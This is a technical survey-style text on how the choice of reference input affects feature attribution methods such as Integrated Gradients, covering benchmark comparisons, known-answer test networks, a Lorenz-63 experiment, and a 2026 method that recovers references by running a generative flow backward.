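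Barkan and colleagues compared BEE with 13 other methods on ImageNet photographs, using eight measures and five classifiers. With ResNet101, Integrated Gradients scored 13.49 on deletion and 39.87 on insertion. Iterated Integrated Attributions, an earlier method that also uses hidden layers but has a constant reference, scored 13.18 and 48.01. BEE scored 11.19 and 51.15, and continued learning improved these scores to 10.42 and 51.73.

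BEE has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses its map using the same measure reported in the results, while the other methods had no choice of maps. If eight maps were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, following a bell curve, the best of the eight would on average score about 1.4 standard deviations better than the mean. BEE also runs a separate search for each measure, so its deletion and insertion scores can come from different maps of the same image. A stricter test would choose the map with one measure and score it with another.

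The learning itself seems to help. When Barkan and colleagues drew the five types equally often and kept the best map, the method did significantly worse than BEE. The results show that the choice of reference can improve a test score considerably, but they don't show that the highest-scoring map describes the model more accurately.

They also counted how often each type of reference produced the best map for ResNet101:

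| Type of reference | Share of wins, deletion | Share of wins, insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Noise centred on the observed activations | 19% | 41% |
| Uniform noise | 51% | 26% |
| Blurred copy | 24% | 9% |
| Constant | 4% | 13% |
| Training images | 2% | 11% |

For the same model, uniform noise won most often on deletion and centred noise won most often on insertion. Each came first on four of the eight measures. The shares of wins may exaggerate the differences, since a trained BEE draws the favoured types more often.

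Constant references won only 4 per cent of the time on the standard deletion test, even though it replaces pixels with a constant colour, black. This doesn't contradict the argument about replacement values, because the references were constant activations in a late layer, and a black image doesn't produce constant activations there. The result suggests that a reference can do well on a deletion test for reasons other than sharing the test's replacement values. Barkan and colleagues report that the overall trends in their results held when they replaced pixels with other values.

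### Networks with known answers

Another approach is to build a network whose workings are known and check the attributions against the right answer. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of such tests, named after the unit tests programmers use to check one piece of software at a time. The tabular tests pair synthetic data with small networks, each with weights set by hand to produce one kind of behaviour.

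The simplest network computes a weighted sum. Suppose a feature has a weight of 3 and a value of 2. Its attribution is $3(2 - x')$, where $x'$ is the reference value, so the attribution is 6 if the reference is 0, 3 if it is 1, and 0 if it is 2. If the answer key gives 6, its designers assumed a reference of 0. Any exact number in the key depends on an assumed reference, so the test measures whether an attribution uses the same reference as the designers.

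One of the tests relies on such a judgement about what zero means. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the likelihood of a severe heart condition from heart rate. A heart rate of 0 means the heart has stopped, so they want its attribution to be non-zero. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference must give it an attribution of zero and so fails the test, but it can pass with a normal heart rate as the reference. This is a good reason to reject the all-zero reference, but it comes from medical knowledge, not from the network's weights.

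Other tests have a correct answer that is the same for every reference. In one network, some features add the same amount to every class's logit, so they have no effect on the class probabilities. If the score is a probability, Integrated Gradients gives these features zero attribution whatever the reference is. This test can reveal a faulty attribution method, but it can't rank references.

Known answers are still useful for finding mistakes in methods and software. Lee and colleagues report that their tests revealed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

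### One temperature forecast, three comparisons

A classifier's user can compare a prediction with a neutral one or with another class. A model that predicts a quantity such as temperature has no classes, so its user has to decide what to compare the prediction with. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Mamalakis and colleagues that shows how much this decision matters. The network in that study predicts the global mean temperature from a map of a year's temperatures.

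| Reference | What the attributions explain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Why the prediction was 15.4°C instead of 0°C | Large attributions across the tropics and subtropics |
| Mean map for 1850–1880 | Why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period | Land and mid-latitude oceans stand out |
| Map for 2025 | Why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler than 2025 | Small attributions, with no sign of El Niño |

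Each of these comparisons makes physical sense. Someone studying global warming would want the 1850–1880 reference because it fits their question, not because it did better on a test. The study also found that Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, another method that needs a reference, gave almost identical results when they used the same one. In that study, the choice of reference mattered much more than the choice between the two methods.

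### A chaotic system with known equations

Higgs and colleagues ran their own experiment on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of fluid heated from below that is a standard example of chaos. Three numbers describe its state, and they change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

Over time, the state traces a butterfly shape, circling one wing and then crossing to the other. The researchers trained a small network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead, and its forecasts explained 99.99 per cent of the variance in the test data.

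Because they knew the equations, they could also calculate attributions for the system itself, using the Integrated Gradients formula with the derivative from the equations in place of the network's gradient. These attributions closely matched the network's. Attribution sizes had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 when the physical calculation used the same kind of formula as the attribution method, but only 0.19 to 0.33 when it used a different kind. One variant of another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, was an exception.

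This physical answer also depends on a reference, because the integral needs a starting point. Changing the reference changes the answers from both the network and the equations, so a close match between them cannot show which reference is best.

In a separate demonstration, Higgs and colleagues changed the reference from the mean state to one at the far edge of the left wing. The two wings had received roughly similar attributions with the mean, but with the new reference, attributions were close to zero for states near it and grew toward the right wing. They also tried SHAP with a background of real states close to the one being explained, and the result resembled a map of the plain gradient. With a background this close to the input, SHAP mainly measures how the forecast responds to small changes.

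They warn that the mean state may never occur, as is common in systems with many variables. The Lorenz equations show how this can happen. They stay the same if $x$ and $y$ both change sign, so over a long run both average zero, while $z$ averages a positive number. But if $x$ and $y$ are both exactly zero, the equations keep them there and $z$ shrinks toward zero. A system that keeps circling the two wings of the Lorenz attractor can therefore never pass through its own mean. A network trained on real states was given no examples of that state, so its output there may have little meaning.

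The straight line between the reference and the input may pass through impossible states even when both are realistic. Higgs and colleagues recommend choosing references from real states, such as training examples or an observed state with similar large-scale conditions.

The experiment also shows a risk of taking the correct attributions from the data instead of the model. The network's attributions agreed least with the physical ones on the wings, where its forecasts were most accurate. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well without learning the right sensitivities. An attribution that disagrees with the physics may therefore still describe the network correctly. The hand-built networks in XAI-Units avoid this problem because their weights determine the correct attributions.

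### Judging by attribution error

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) propose replacing deletion tests with attribution error, which measures how far the sum of the attributions is from the score gap.

They object to deletion because it looks at one part at a time. Their example is a couple who have a child. Without the father there would be no child, so a deletion test would give him all the credit, although the same is true of the mother. The bill has this problem when the replacement values are zero, because each feature then appears to account for all of it.

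Cui and Fan also reject the advice to choose a reference with a near-zero score. Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs and outputs a class and box coordinates for each one. It still produces boxes when given a black image, and no set of coordinates is an obvious equivalent of "no prediction". They conclude that the user should choose the reference by looking only at the input, and that any input can serve as the reference as long as the attributions are read as explaining the difference from that reference.

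On 1,194 photographs, they compared their version of Integrated Gradients with ODAM, which uses only one gradient. For class probabilities, ODAM's error was 0.98. Their method's error was 0.27 with features from the same part of the network and 0.03 with features closer to the output. They acknowledge that this comparison is not strictly appropriate, because the two methods use different references.

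Attribution error is another name for the completeness check. It can show that a calculation needs more steps or that a single gradient is too crude, but not which reference is best. With Integrated Gradients, every reference in the running example gives an error of zero. Sarpong and Commey call this check trivial for methods that have completeness as an axiom.

An attribution can have no error and still be useless. For example, dividing the score gap equally among all the pixels would give no error without using the gradients at all. Choosing the reference with the lowest error would not work either, because the observed input itself would always have the lowest error or tie for it, and using it as the reference would make the score gap and every attribution zero.

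Cui and Fan use a black image in their experiments because they think it best matches how people and models perceive pictures. Sarpong and Commey say an all-zero reference is almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. Measuring attribution error cannot show which view is right.

### What a study should state

Sarpong and Commey don't think it is a fault in itself for attributions to change with the reference. They call it a failure only if researchers do not say which reference they used, or if they present the result as the one true attribution.

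Under their ten-item reporting checklist, authors should state the assumptions behind their attributions, including the reference, the path and the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent. For methods that alter the input at random, they should report how they chose the alterations. For methods that pass a quantity backward through the network, they should report the rule for dividing it.

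The survey also advises using several different measures and reporting where they disagree, because a method that ranks first on one measure often ranks last on another.

When two attribution methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their references and value functions, and then measuring how much of the difference comes from approximation. A study should report that the methods really disagree only if all of these match.

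These checks would be useful for interpreting the results of *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026), which applied five methods to a network that detects depression from recordings of brain activity. The gradient-based methods largely agreed with those that alter the input, while DeepSHAP gave noticeably different results. Before concluding that DeepSHAP had found something the others missed, a reader would need to know what each method compared the recordings with.

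## 2026: a reference recovered by running a generative model backward

Zhang and colleagues take the reference from a generative model, a network trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data. An image generator normally turns random noise into a picture. They run the generator backward, from the observed picture to the noise that would have produced it, and use that noise as the reference. Each input has its own reference, which doesn't depend on the model being explained.

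### How a differential equation turns noise into data

Diffusion models and their relatives power many image generators. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show that the main versions share a common core, a learned velocity field $v(x, t)$. For every point $x$ and every time $t$ from 0 to 1, the field gives a direction and a speed. To generate an image, one draws a starting point $x(0)$ from a simple noise distribution, usually independent Gaussian noise for each pixel, and follows the field:

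$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v\big(x(t), t\big).$$

The point reached at $t = 1$ is the new image. The motion follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), so the starting point determines the whole path. If the velocity varies smoothly with position, exactly one solution passes through each point at each time. Reversing the motion from an image at $t = 1$ therefore leads to a single noise point at $t = 0$.

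Rectified flow is a simple way to learn the velocity field. The trainer draws a noise point $z_0$ and a data point $z_1$, joins them with a straight line, and picks a random time $t$. The network receives only the time and the point on the line at that time, and has to predict the velocity $z_1 - z_0$. Training minimises the mean squared error:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta\big((1-t)z_0 + t z_1,\ t\big) - (z_1 - z_0)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

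In the first round, the trainer usually pairs noise and data at random. Many lines then pass close to the same point in different directions, but the network can output only one velocity there. The squared error is smallest when it outputs the mean,

$$v(x, t) = \mathbb{E}\big[z_1 - z_0 \,\big|\, (1-t)z_0 + t z_1 = x\big].$$

Moving every point at the mean velocity still carries the noise distribution to the data distribution, because the same amount of probability enters and leaves each region as before. But a single point no longer follows a straight training line. Its path bends wherever the mean direction changes, and it usually ends at a different data point from the one it was paired with.

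Reflow is a second round of training that straightens the paths. The trainer runs the first flow from many noise points, records where each one ends, and trains a new velocity field on these pairs. Each noise point is now paired with a single endpoint, so the network has less conflict between the lines to average out.

### Solving backward, then forward

With a trained velocity field $v$, a score $f$ and an observed input $x$, the attribution takes four steps:

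```
x_ref  = solution at t = 0 of dx/dt = v(x, t), starting from x at t = 1
states = solution of the same equation forward from x_ref,
         stored at t = 0, 1/K, 2/K, ..., 1
states[K] = x

total = list of d zeros
for k = 0 to K-1:
    g     = gradient of f at states[k]
    total = total + g * (states[k+1] - states[k])    (feature by feature)
return total
```

The loop approximates the path integral from the first section with a sum. It needs $K + 1$ stored states and $K$ gradients, and Zhang and colleagues use $K = 50$ by default. The method also requires solving the two ODEs. The ODE solver adapts its step sizes, so the number of velocity field evaluations is separate from $K$.

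Solving backward and then forward introduces small numerical errors, so the path may end slightly off the observed input. Overwriting the last state with the observed input corrects the endpoint, but it also hides the size of the mismatch, which becomes part of the last interval. The completeness check uses the corrected path, so it can look fine even if the solver was inaccurate. It therefore makes sense to measure the mismatch before overwriting the state.

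Expected Gradients draws many references independently of the input and averages over them. This method uses a single reference determined by the input, so it has no sampling error, but its attributions depend on how well the generator was trained.

### The bill with Gaussian data

The running example can be solved by hand. Suppose the number of items in past orders follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the price follows an independent Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. This allows negative values, which real orders would not have. The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for both features. The observed order is again (2, 1), with a bill of 2.

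Take one feature with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The mixture $(1-t)z_0 + tz_1$ has the mean $tm$ and the standard deviation

$$s_t = \sqrt{(1-t)^2 + t^2\sigma^2}.$$

With Gaussian noise and Gaussian data, the mean velocity is a linear function of position:

$$v(x, t) = m + \frac{s_t'}{s_t}\,(x - tm),$$

where $s_t'$ is the rate at which $s_t$ changes. The solutions of the ODE are

$$x(t) = tm + z\,s_t,$$

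as one can check by differentiating. At $t = 0$ this equals $z$, and at $t = 1$ it equals $m + z\sigma$. Running the flow backward from an observed value $x$ therefore gives $z = (x - m)/\sigma$, the number of standard deviations by which $x$ exceeds the mean. Statisticians call this the standard score. The order (2, 1) is one standard deviation above the mean in both features, so its recovered reference is (1, 1).

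Along the straight line from (1, 1), the number of items gets an attribution of 1 and the price gets 0, as in the table in the first section. Along the one-round flow's path, the price starts at 1, dips to 0.8 at $t = 0.6$, and returns to 1. It falls while the order has about 1.06 items on average, which lowers the bill by 0.21, and rises while the order has about 1.76, which raises the bill by 0.35. The price therefore gets an attribution of 0.14, and the number of items gets the remaining 0.86.

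The algorithm with $K = 2$ gives a rough version of this. The stored states are (1, 1), (1.207, 0.809) and (2, 1). The gradient of the bill at $(x_1, x_2)$ is $(x_2, x_1)$, so the first interval contributes (0.207, −0.191) and the second (0.641, 0.231). These add up to (0.849, 0.040). The two components total 0.89, which is less than the score gap of 1. With $K = 50$ the shortfall is about 0.006.

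| Method for the order (2, 1) | Mean score of the references | Score gap | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients over past orders | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Expected Gradients over the noise | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Recovered reference, straight line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovered reference, one-round flow | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The second and third rows use the same noise distribution for the references, but Expected Gradients compares the order with the whole distribution, while the recovered-reference method compares it with a single noise point. That difference alone reduces the price's share of the total attribution from half to zero.

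One round of reflow would remove the curve in this example. The first flow pairs each $z$ with $m + \sigma z$, and the straight lines between paired points never pass through the same point at the same time. A perfectly trained second flow would follow these lines and give (1, 0).

### Dividing the credit along a given path

Zhang and colleagues justify their method in two steps. They first take the path as given and ask how to divide the score gap among the features. At time $t$, feature $i$ changes the score at the rate

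$$h_i(t) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t),$$

which they call the feature's coordinate trace. Their theorem states that the path integral, $\phi_i = \int_0^1 h_i(t)\,dt$, is the only rule that meets their conditions. These include completeness, linearity, a zero for features that contribute nothing along the path, and the condition that a feature's attribution depends only on its own trace.

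The proof also requires separability. For any trace $h_i$ that some score produces, there must be another score $g$ with the same trace for feature $i$ and a trace of zero for every other feature. The argument is then short:

1. For $g$, all the other features receive zero, so by completeness feature $i$ receives the whole score gap of $g$.
2. By the chain rule, this gap is the sum of the integrals of all the traces. Only $h_i$ is not zero, so the gap is $\int_0^1 h_i(t)\,dt$.
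3. Feature $i$ has the same trace in $f$ as in $g$, so it must receive the same attribution in $f$.

The theorem excludes, for instance, a rule that splits the score gap equally, because it gives credit to features that contributed nothing. It also excludes a rule that counts the second half of the path double, because the attributions would no longer add up to the score gap. However, the condition that an attribution may depend only on the trace already assumes most of the path integral, since the trace is the quantity being integrated.

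Separability can also fail if a path returns to a point it has already visited. Suppose a path for the bill goes around a loop. The bill is the same before and after, but the number of items may have contributed +0.3 along the way and the price −0.3. Separability requires a score with the +0.3 and no other contribution. That score would have to be 0.3 higher on the second visit to the same point, which is impossible because a function has only one value at each point. Zhang and colleagues therefore explicitly assume separability. A straight line between two different points never revisits a point, so the problem does not arise there, provided the theorem allows a wide enough range of scores.

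### Choosing the path by least action

The second step is choosing the path. Rather than looking for a good curve for each image, Zhang and colleagues consider every way of moving the entire noise distribution to the data distribution between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. They choose the one with the least kinetic action, the mean squared speed of the moving points:

$$\mathcal{A} = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v(x(t), t)\big\rVert_2^2\,dt.$$

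If a point moves between two positions a distance $L$ apart in one unit of time, its mean squared speed is at least $L^2$. It equals $L^2$ only if the point moves in a straight line at constant speed. The flow with the least action must therefore move every point this way, and its action is the mean squared distance between each noise point and the data point where it ends. The optimal transport coupling pairs noise with data so that this distance is as small as possible, and it is unique under the paper's regularity assumptions.

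In the running example, random pairing gives a mean squared distance of 4.5. The optimal pairing joins each noise point to the order with the same standard scores and gives 1.5. The one-round flow uses the same optimal pairs, but its detours raise the action to 2.14. Finding these pairs in the first round is specific to Gaussian data. With other data, a one-round flow can also lead back to a different reference than the optimal pairing does.

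Let $x_0^\ast$ be the noise point that the optimal coupling assigns to the input $x$. The path is then $\gamma(t) = (1-t)x_0^\ast + tx$, and the path integral becomes

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}^\ast)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big((1-t)x_0^\ast + tx\big)\,dt = \mathrm{IG}_i(x; x_0^\ast).$$

In its ideal form, the method is therefore ordinary Integrated Gradients with a new rule for choosing the reference. Zhang and colleagues say so, and say that optimal transport contributes the pairing and the choice of reference. Any curve in a learned path departs from the ideal, and in the running example the 0.14 for the price comes entirely from that curve.

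The theory selects a single path only after someone has chosen the reference distribution and a way of measuring distance. Zhang and colleagues state this condition, and they don't claim that least action is always the best principle. These choices matter in practice. If the noise in the running example had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the recovered reference would be (0.1, 0.1), and the attributions would be about 1.05 for the number of items and 0.95 for the price. As the noise approaches zero, the method becomes Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference. The noise level therefore affects what the attributions explain, although people who build image generators have no reason to consider attributions when they set it.

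The reference distribution also does not have to be noise. Lai and colleagues point out that a flow can connect any two distributions. One could train a flow from healthy to diseased scans and run it backward from a patient's scan to recover a healthy scan as the reference. This would resemble the healthy versions that Geiger and colleagues generated, with transport between the two groups determining which healthy scan is paired with the patient's. The flows that Zhang and colleagues used all start from noise.

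### How errors in the flow affect the attributions

A learned velocity field is never exactly the ideal one. The stability theorem of Zhang and colleagues limits how far the attributions can be off as a result. Suppose the two fields differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every relevant point and time. The two paths both end at the observed input, so they agree at $t = 1$ and drift apart as one follows them backward. A standard result on differential equations, Grönwall's inequality, gives

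$$\lVert \gamma(t) - \hat\gamma(t) \rVert_2 \le e^{L_v}\varepsilon,$$

where $\gamma$ is the ideal path, $\hat\gamma$ the learned one, and $L_v$ the Lipschitz constant of the velocity fields, the most that the velocity can change per unit of distance. The attribution multiplies a gradient by a velocity, so both the shift in position and the error in velocity affect it. Adding up these effects gives the bound

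$$|\phi_i - \hat\phi_i| \le \Big[B_g\big(L_v e^{L_v} + 1\big) + B_v L_g e^{L_v}\Big]\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $B_g$ is the largest size of the score's gradient, $L_g$ is the most this gradient can change per unit of distance, and $B_v$ is the highest speed. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the bound, which supports the advice to train a better generator.

The bound is probably useless as a guarantee for a particular image, though, because it grows exponentially with $L_v$. If these three constants are all 1, the number in square brackets is about 6 for $L_v = 1$ and about 240,000 for $L_v = 10$. We should expect a high $L_v$ whenever the data hardly vary in some direction, as with the difference between two neighbouring pixels. For a single Gaussian feature with standard deviation $\sigma < 1$, the ideal velocity field has $L_v = (1-\sigma)/\sigma$. If $\sigma = 0.05$, then $L_v = 19$, and $e^{19}$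 is about 180 million.

The true error can be far smaller than the bound. Solving the equation for this feature shows that the recovered reference moves by at most $3.2\varepsilon$. The bound is so much larger because it assumes the velocity changes as steeply along the whole path as it does near the end. Only experiments can show how sensitive the attributions are for a real generator.

The theorem also assumes that the score's gradient changes smoothly. Networks built from units like $\max(0, x)$, including the image classifiers in the experiments, break this assumption at their kinks. Zhang and colleagues say that the guarantee holds only under its stated conditions and that they test stability experimentally for the networks they use.

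### A reference that still contains the input

A generative flow is invertible, so running it forward from the recovered reference reproduces the observed input. The reference therefore contains all the information in the input, in a different form. In the running example, anyone who knows the means and standard deviations can work out from the reference (1, 1) that the order was (2, 1).

Sundararajan and colleagues asked for a reference without any signal. The reference recovered from a photograph looks like static to a person if the generator works well, and a classifier may not be able to detect anything in it either, but it still encodes the photograph. It would therefore be wrong to say that the attributions show what the features contributed "compared with no information."

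Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, define the path by how much information about the input is revealed along it. Their method, Reveal-IG, replaces the single intermediate input with a distribution of inputs around the observed one. The attributions explain how the model's expected output changes as more information is revealed. They sum to the total change in expected output, so completeness holds in this form. With a flow, by contrast, the start of the path contains as much information about the input as the end.

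A single noise reference also brings back a problem that Sturmfels and colleagues reduced by averaging over many random images. Under ideal transport, a pixel close to its recovered value receives almost no attribution. Similarly, the price in the running example is twice the average, but the straight line gives it an attribution of zero because its standard score of 1 happens to equal its value of 1.

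### When the reference equals the input

The recovered reference can match the input in every feature at once. Suppose the number of items has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. The order (2, 1) is now two standard deviations above the mean in items and one in price, so the recovered reference is the order itself, (2, 1). The score gap and every attribution are then zero, even though the bill of 2 is four times what the average order would cost. The one-round flow also gives zeros, because its path runs straight from (2, 1) to (1.6, 0.8) and back along the same line.

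For tables of data, standardising the columns could cause this for every row. Analysts often do this by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the columns are also independent and roughly Gaussian, the data then have the same distribution as the noise. The least-action flow leaves every point where it is, so each input is its own reference and all attributions are zero for any model. Zhang and colleagues name tables of continuous data as a natural next step but have not tested them. Anyone who tries should first check that the recovered references differ meaningfully from the inputs.

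The reference depends on the coding of the data in other ways, too. The standard score of the price is 1 whether the shop records the price in whole units of currency, in cents, or as the difference from a usual price of 1. The number 1 means something else in each case:

| How the shop records the price | What the reference (1, 1) means | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
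| In units of currency | One item at a price of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In cents | One item at a price of 0.01 | 0.505 | 1.485 |
| As the difference from 1 | One item at a price of 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Kindermans and colleagues found this same weakness in the all-zero reference. It occurs here because the noise always has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in whatever units the generator uses. Users of the method should therefore report both the generator and how its inputs were scaled.

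### A different score gap for every input

With a recovered reference, the score that each input is compared with can change from input to input, unlike with a fixed reference or background. This makes attributions harder to compare between inputs, as with Weighted Integrated Gradients. The table returns to the original standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 and uses the straight line.

| Order | Recovered reference | Score at the reference | Score gap | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
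|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last row explains why an empty order costs less than an order for minus one item at a price of minus 1. The arithmetic is correct, but a shopkeeper would have no reason to make this comparison. A similar problem arises when the reference input for an image classifier is a picture of static. The classifier was trained on photographs that look nothing like static, so its score for that picture has no obvious meaning, yet the attributions have to add up to the difference between that score and the score for the image being explained.

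The score gap is easy to interpret only when averaged over many inputs. If the flow is exact, the references recovered from a large dataset are distributed like the noise. The mean score gap is then the mean score of the data minus the mean score of the noise, the same as for Expected Gradients with noise as its background.

### Leaving the explained model out of the choice

FRInGe and IG² follow the explained model's gradients to find their references. Zhang and colleagues keep the generator separate from the classifier being explained. The generator determines the path, and the classifier's gradients only divide the score along it. The classifier's weaknesses therefore cannot distort the reference, and implementation invariance holds. Someone comparing two classifiers on the same photograph can use the same path for both, without retraining the generator.

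The disadvantage is that the method does not steer the reference toward a useful prediction. The classifier may give the static a neutral score, or it may confidently assign it to a class. If that is the class the user wants explained, the score gap would be small or negative. As with generated healthy images, a user should check the model's score for the reference before reading the attributions. If the score is unsuitable, the method offers no alternative, because the flow leads back to only one reference.

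Zhang and colleagues warn that a generator trained on data with gaps or misleading correlations can produce misleading paths, so the attributions may reflect the generator's biases as well as the classifier's behaviour. They recommend checking the generator's quality and not relying on the attributions alone.

### Diffusion trajectories

A diffusion model can replace the rectified flow. A procedure called DDIM makes the model's denoising path deterministic, so one can also follow it backward. Zhang and colleagues also include DDIM paths in their experiments.

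The main difference lies in how the two models mix noise and data. Rectified flow uses the weights $1 - t$ and $t$, which add up to 1. In the usual diffusion model, the squares of the weights add up to 1. If $a$ is the weight of the data, the path for a Gaussian feature is

$$x(a) = am + z\sqrt{1 - a^2 + a^2\sigma^2}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

For the order (2, 1), the path again starts at the reference (1, 1) but bends the other way. The price rises above 1 while the order has few items, then falls back to 1 while it has more. The attributions are about 1.10 for the number of items and −0.10 for the price.

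Along this path, a larger order or a higher price never lowers the bill, and neither feature ends below its starting value. The negative attribution therefore violates Lundstrom and colleagues' axiom of non-decreasing positivity. The uniqueness theorem for a given path does not rule out this violation, because it covers curved paths of this kind. With an exact generator, the straight line, the rectified flow and the diffusion path have the same endpoints in this example, but they give the price attributions of 0, 0.14 and −0.10, respectively. A user who wants the recovered reference without this ambiguity can join it to the input with a straight line.

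### Generative models that supply only the path

Other methods use a generative model but leave the choice of reference to the user. They aim to avoid the unrealistic images on the straight line between the reference and the input, where the classifier's gradients may be unreliable.

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the short codes of a variational autoencoder (VAE) to choose the path from the reference to the input. It measures the length of a curve through the space of codes by how much the decoded image changes along it, then integrates the classifier's gradient along the shortest curve. *Denoising Diffusion Path* (2024) uses a diffusion model for a similar purpose, to keep the intermediate images closer to the training data.

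The shortest curve through the codes is computed without the classifier, so it can cross regions where the classifier's gradients are noisy. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MA-GIG, a method that tries to avoid these regions. It encodes the reference and the input, then moves from one code to the other in steps. At each step it decodes the current code, calculates how strongly the classifier's score responds to each entry of the code, and changes only the entries with the weakest response. It then computes the attribution by summing gradient times change over the decoded images.

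An autoencoder rarely reproduces an image exactly, so MA-GIG replaces the first and last decoded images with the actual reference and input. The mismatch then falls in the first and last intervals, much as it does at the end of the path when the backward-forward algorithm overwrites its last state. A black image may be especially hard to encode if the training photographs contain nothing like it.

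On any of these curved paths, a pixel that is black in both the reference and the input can receive an attribution, but the attributions still sum to the input's score minus a black image's score. A better path can make the gradients more trustworthy, but someone who thinks black is the wrong comparison for a photograph of a blackbird still has to choose another reference.

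## 2026: what the experiments show about the recovered reference

A recovered reference comes with its own path, so a better test result could come from either the reference or the path. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects on a subset of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They compared ordinary Integrated Gradients from a fixed reference, the flow's slightly curved path from the recovered reference, and a straight line from the recovered reference, all with the same number of steps.

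| Method | Black deletion (lower is better) | Blur deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, straight line | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| Recovered reference, flow path | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |
| Recovered reference, straight line | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |

The first and last rows both use straight lines, so the difference between them comes from the reference. The recovered reference does better on all three tests. Following the flow's curve instead of the straight line makes both deletion scores slightly worse and the insertion score slightly better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the curve gives no consistent advantage, which fits their theory, since the ideal version of their method is Integrated Gradients with a particular reference. The result also suggests a way to save computation, because the straight line requires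 solving the differential equation backward to find the reference, but not forward again.

The recovered reference lowers the blur deletion score by 22 per cent but the black deletion score by only 5 per cent. A black fixed reference would explain this difference, because black replacement pixels would then favour it, but Zhang and colleagues do not say which fixed reference they used. In the ImageNet comparison by Kim and colleagues, replacing an all-zero reference with a blurred copy nearly doubled the score of plain Integrated Gradients. The ablation therefore shows only that the recovered reference beats one fixed reference, which may have been weak. Zhang and colleagues also give no sample size or spread for the ablation, so the smallest differences in the table could be due to chance.

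### The missing control

Unlike a fixed reference, the recovered reference is noise, and it is the particular noise point that the flow connects to the given photograph. The ablation changes both properties at once. No experiment uses a straight line between a photograph and an independently drawn noise point, so these results don't show whether the connection to the photograph helps.

Comparing an input with another input's recovered reference can change the attributions greatly. In the running example with Gaussian past orders, the order (2, 1) has the recovered reference (1, 1), and the straight line between them gives an attribution of 1 to the number of items and 0 to the price. The empty order has the recovered reference (−1, −1), which is an equally likely noise point. If (2, 1) is compared with that reference instead, the score gap is still 1, but the number of items gets 0 and the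 price gets 1.

A simple control would swap the recovered references among the test photographs. This would keep the same set of references, including any flaws introduced by the generator, and break only the link between each reference and its photograph. If the deletion scores stayed the same, random noise would do just as well and the generator would be unnecessary. If they got worse, the link would justify running the generator. The scores could plausibly stay the same, because uniform noise was among the better references in the 2020 tests by Sturmfels and colleagues, although they averaged over many draws.

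### The image benchmarks

The main benchmarks use two ResNet-18 classifiers, both about 98 per cent accurate. One sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and the other predicts the gender label of 256 × 256 pixel celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ. Zhang and colleagues tested only images that the classifier got right with confidence above 0.8, so the benchmarks do not cover the mistakes that a developer might most want to explain.

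The table gives the mean deletion score and its standard deviation. SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation do not use a reference. SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input, and Guided Backpropagation changes how gradients pass back through the network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, zeros | CIFAR-10, blur | CelebA-HQ, zeros | CelebA-HQ, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered reference, flow path | 0.456 ± 0.967 | 1.311 ± 1.177 | 0.184 ± 0.320 | 0.926 ± 0.587 |
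| DDIM path | 0.444 ± 0.940 | 1.360 ± 1.143 | 0.175 ± 0.321 | 0.897 ± 0.579 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.670 ± 0.965 | 1.931 ± 1.105 | 0.188 ± 0.304 | 1.108 ± 0.662 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.691 ± 0.975 | 1.978 ± 1.050 | 0.188 ± 0.305 | 1.107 ± 0.663 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.525 ± 0.923 | 1.216 ± 1.202 | 0.216 ± 0.356 | 0.631 ± 0.483 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.966 ± 0.978 | 1.627 ± 1.064 | 0.222 ± 0.313 | 0.475 ± 0.434 |

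On CIFAR-10, the flow does better than Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP with both blur and zeros as the replacement. On CelebA-HQ, it does better with blur, but with zeros the three methods perform almost equally.

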